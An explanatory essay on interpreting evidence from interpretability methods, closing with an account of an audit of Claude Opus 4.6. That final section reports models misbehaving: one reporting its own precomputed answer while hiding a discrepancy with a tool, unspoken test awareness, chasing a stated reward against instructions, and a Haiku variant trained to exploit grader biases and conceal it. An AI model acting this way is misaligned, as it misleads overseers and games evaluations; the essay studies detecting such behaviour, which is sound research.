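Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that a model uses a certain feature. Each method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the model uses the feature and 0.3 if it does not. (These numbers are only illustrative, since researchers rarely know the real error rates.) Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

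odds after = odds before × P(results if the model uses it) / P(results if it does not)

One positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, which raises the probability to 0.73. A second positive result from an independent method multiplies them by 2.67 again.

| Results | Probability that the model uses the feature |
|---|---|
| One positive | 0.73 |
| Two positives from independent methods | 0.88 |
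| Two positives, where one method copies the other half the time | 0.79 |
| Two positives, where one method always copies the other | 0.73 |
| One positive and one negative | 0.43 |
| Two negatives from independent methods | 0.08 |

With these error rates, a negative result divides the odds by 3.5, which is a slightly larger change than a positive result makes. One positive and one negative result together therefore lower the odds slightly.

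Copying makes agreement less informative but doesn't weaken the evidence from conflict. Two methods can disagree only when neither is copying the other, and in this example copying is equally likely whether or not the model uses the feature, so its probability cancels out of the ratio. Researchers should therefore discount agreement between closely related methods, but not conflict.

### When variety adds less than expected

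Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, showed that two positive results from the same instrument can raise confidence more than two from separate instruments. Suppose each instrument has only a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives positive results at random 20 per cent of the time. Starting from 0.5, two positives from separate instruments raise our confidence to 0.84, while two from the same instrument raise it to 0.88. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repeated result is also evidence that the instrument works.

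Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, object to the assumption that an unreliable instrument errs at random, since it may be biased in the same direction every time. If we keep the same numbers but assume that an unreliable instrument always reads positive or always reads negative, repeating the measurement leaves our confidence at 0.69, where it was after one result. Agreement between two separate instruments still raises it to 0.84. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, likewise find that how much agreement should raise confidence depends on how one models unreliability.

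Interpretability has both random errors and errors shared across analyses. The features in a dictionary depend partly on its random starting values, so finding the same feature in a retrained dictionary is evidence that the feature doesn't just reflect those values. But if the harmful prompts in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, every analysis of that dataset is biased in the same way, and retraining on the same prompts will not remove the bias.

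Claveau and Grenier also distinguish between using a new source and testing a new prediction. In their comparisons, separate sources always confirmed a hypothesis more than a shared one did. But testing two of its predictions sometimes confirmed it less than testing one prediction twice, even when the sources were probably reliable. Their formulas show that this can happen when the prediction tested twice would almost never hold unless the hypothesis were true. In that case, a circuit researcher may learn more by repeating one decisive experiment with better controls than by adding a weaker experiment of a different kind. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb.

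### Ruling out other explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that we should look for new evidence that rules out an explanation the earlier evidence left open, rather than for evidence that is statistically independent. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected something peculiar to that plant, but pollen from other plants moved too. Powdered minerals also moved, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were valuable even though they were far from independent, since they shared most of their equipment and conditions.

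On Schupbach's account, a new test strengthens the case for a hypothesis if the hypothesis would explain a positive result well and a rival would explain a negative one well. Suppose a refusal direction matches a set of dictionary features, but both might reflect the topics of the harmful prompts instead of refusal. Testing harmful and harmless prompts about the same topics can separate these explanations, whereas another analysis of the original prompts can't, because both explanations predict agreement. If a positive result has probability 0.8 when the features represent refusal and 0.1 when they represent topics, it multiplies the odds of refusal over topics by eight.

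Haseeb and Tahir tested another explanation for the attention heads they linked to emergent misalignment. They had chosen the heads in a model trained on bad medical advice, so the heads might have carried only what any medical training adds. Replacing the same five heads in a model trained on good medical advice changed its relative preference for misaligned answers by only 0.004, while replacing three of them in the misaligned model changed that model's preference by 0.057. The samples were only nine or ten prompts, but the test addresses the alternative explanation, and finding more shared heads would not.

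Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account has limits when the agreeing results come from models instead of experiments. These limits may matter more for dictionaries, which are simplified models of a network's activations, than for patching, which is an experiment on the network itself.

### How circuits and directions lose their independence

Circuit analysis and representation-level methods are often not independent, even though they look very different, because researchers use one to set up the other or run both on the same data.

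| What the methods share | Why they might agree anyway | Earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting texts | An accidental difference between the texts can affect both results | Joad and colleagues' refusal features and directions; the answer pairs Haseeb and Tahir used, all written by one model |
| A search that starts from the direction | Features far from the direction cannot appear in the result | Yeo and colleagues' refusal features |
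| A circuit traced towards the direction | Components that work by another route get no credit | Haseeb and Tahir's heads; Gong and colleagues' tool-call features |
| A grader | The same mistake can make both methods look successful | Haseeb and Tahir's single judge; the language models that named, filtered and scored Hiramatsu and colleagues' entries |

Dependence can also arise between two top-down methods. Cheng and colleagues trained two of their three refusal vectors partly on answers from a model they had steered with the third.

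Giving up some independence can be reasonable. Yeo and colleagues' unrestricted search mostly produced noise, so its independence did not make it a useful check. But when a search is restricted, the agreement that the restriction guarantees should add very little confidence. Findings that could have turned out otherwise, such as the effect of the harm features on the refusal features, should add more.

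Most of these faults are fairly easy to fix. A researcher can compute the direction from one set of topics and search for the circuit with another, or rank components without using the direction.

Graders are harder to make independent. Using several language models helps less than it seems to, because they learned from much of the same text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers by the strength of the causal claim. The paper treats agreement between the models only as a consistency check, since all of them had seen interpretability research in training. It also compares their classifications with human judgements on about 25 claims. A check this small can't measure low error rates, but it can reveal a mistake that all the models make.

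Shared assumptions are also hard to notice if nobody writes them down. *Position* (2026), which audits ten well-known interpretability papers, argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

### When a probe works but steering fails

When circuit analysis and representation-level methods conflict, often neither is wrong, because they support different claims. In those cases, the conflict should lower confidence in only one of the claims.

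If a probe detects a concept accurately but pushing the activations along its direction has no effect, this should lower our confidence that the model uses the information, but not that the information is present.

How much a failed steering test should lower confidence that a model uses a feature depends on how often steering fails with features the model does use. In the worked example, a negative result lowered the probability from 0.73 to 0.43. If steering instead fails for half of the features a model uses and 90 per cent of those it does not use, a failure lowers the probability only to 0.60. The smaller change is probably more realistic, because a good probe direction is often a poor steering vector.

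The next step is to steer with the mean difference from the same texts. If that fails too, the researcher can copy the whole activation from a run with the concept into one without it. If this changes the behaviour, most of the useful information at that position lies outside the direction, as Che and Li found for the known-name feature in Gemma. If it has no effect, the model may not use the information there, or it may have a backup elsewhere. Copying activations at several layers and tokens at once would help to distinguish these two cases.

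### When steering works but there is no small circuit

The failed search is mainly evidence against the claim that the behaviour has a compact mechanism. It is weak evidence against the direction, as work on the Othello model showed.

However, successful steering doesn't show that the model normally changes its behaviour this way. As in the patching illusion, steering may act through connections that ordinary text never activates.

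A researcher can test this by setting the direction to values that occur in ordinary text. If the effect disappears, the original push probably created it. If the effect remains, the next step is a circuit search with smaller units, such as the transcoder features that helped explain tool calls. We should become fairly confident that the mechanism is spread out only if searches with several kinds of unit fail.

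### When vectors differ but their circuits match

Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors had low cosine similarity to each other, but their circuits were interchangeable. This should lower confidence in cosine similarity as a test of whether two vectors do the same thing, and in any claim that one of these vectors is "the" refusal direction, since much of each one seems to have no effect on later layers.

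If the vectors work through a small part that they share, that part should be enough on its own. Some of Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it is. When they kept only 9 of the 3,072 coordinates of the mean difference in Llama 3.2 3B, the vector's success at making the model comply with one set of harmful requests fell by only about 5 per cent.

The opposite test would be to remove the shared part of the vectors and steer with the rest. If steering still worked, the vectors would have different contents that happened to pass through the same connections. Tracing the circuit in unsteered refusals would also help, because all of these circuits come from steered runs.

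### When circuits match but the features have different names

If two studies find nearly the same components but describe what they represent differently, one as "harm" and the other as "disapproval", the labels are the first thing to doubt, as with Anthropic's two "green" features.

But the match between the circuits may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Haseeb and Tahir cite Li and Subramani, who found that circuits for different tasks overlapped substantially. Some components may be useful for almost every task, in which case sharing them is little evidence that two behaviours have the same cause.

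To find out, a researcher could copy the activity of the shared components from one behaviour's run into the other's. If the copied activity has the same effect there, the components probably do the same job in both and at least one label is wrong. If it does not, the components carry different information in each case, and the overlap is weaker evidence of a shared function. The researcher could also look for prompts on which the two labels predict different results. For the green features, one such prompt asked for a hex code instead of a colour name.

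### An audit before release

Anthropic used several of these checks when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The audit included a new tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a written description z, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

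‖h − R(z)‖²

This resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of features. The trained versions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable, and so were claims that recurred at several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore treated the descriptions mainly as hypotheses and tested them in other ways.

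In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. Attribution graphs, a circuit-tracing method, largely confirmed this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's. Unlike the descriptions, the graphs also showed that the model had attended to both answers.

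Another case is more convincing because the confirmation came from outside the network, in training data that an error in the descriptions is unlikely to have affected. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any plausible clue, which suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

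The steering results were more mixed. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the descriptions indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered with the difference. This worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation entirely had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier circuit work had found the planning. The failure in Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence against the plan, because the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer.

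Steering towards "mouse" might also have worked just by making that word more likely. A different experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference between the two versions. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it must have worked less directly. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

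The audit also looked for signs of test awareness that were absent from Opus 4.6's written output. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions pointed to test awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the output never mentioned it. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent (2 of 50).

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved as expected. They added a vector to the model's activations to steer it towards or away from recognising tests, and the measure rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. This support is weaker than it seems because the tool describes those same activations, so it could have detected the vector whether or not the model's beliefs had changed. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic is a better test because it doesn't edit the activations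 directly. The measure then fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The descriptions generally agreed with dictionary features, but the two tools conflicted in one experiment. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors using the descriptions could identify the cause of its behavior without seeing the training data. Dictionary features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

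This counts against the claim that the dictionary covered everything important. It is less clear whether the idea in the descriptions came from the activations. The tool began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some information about the biases, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that a tool trained at a later layer did not mention the idea, which suggests that the activations matter. Starting the tool from the unaltered model would be a stronger test.
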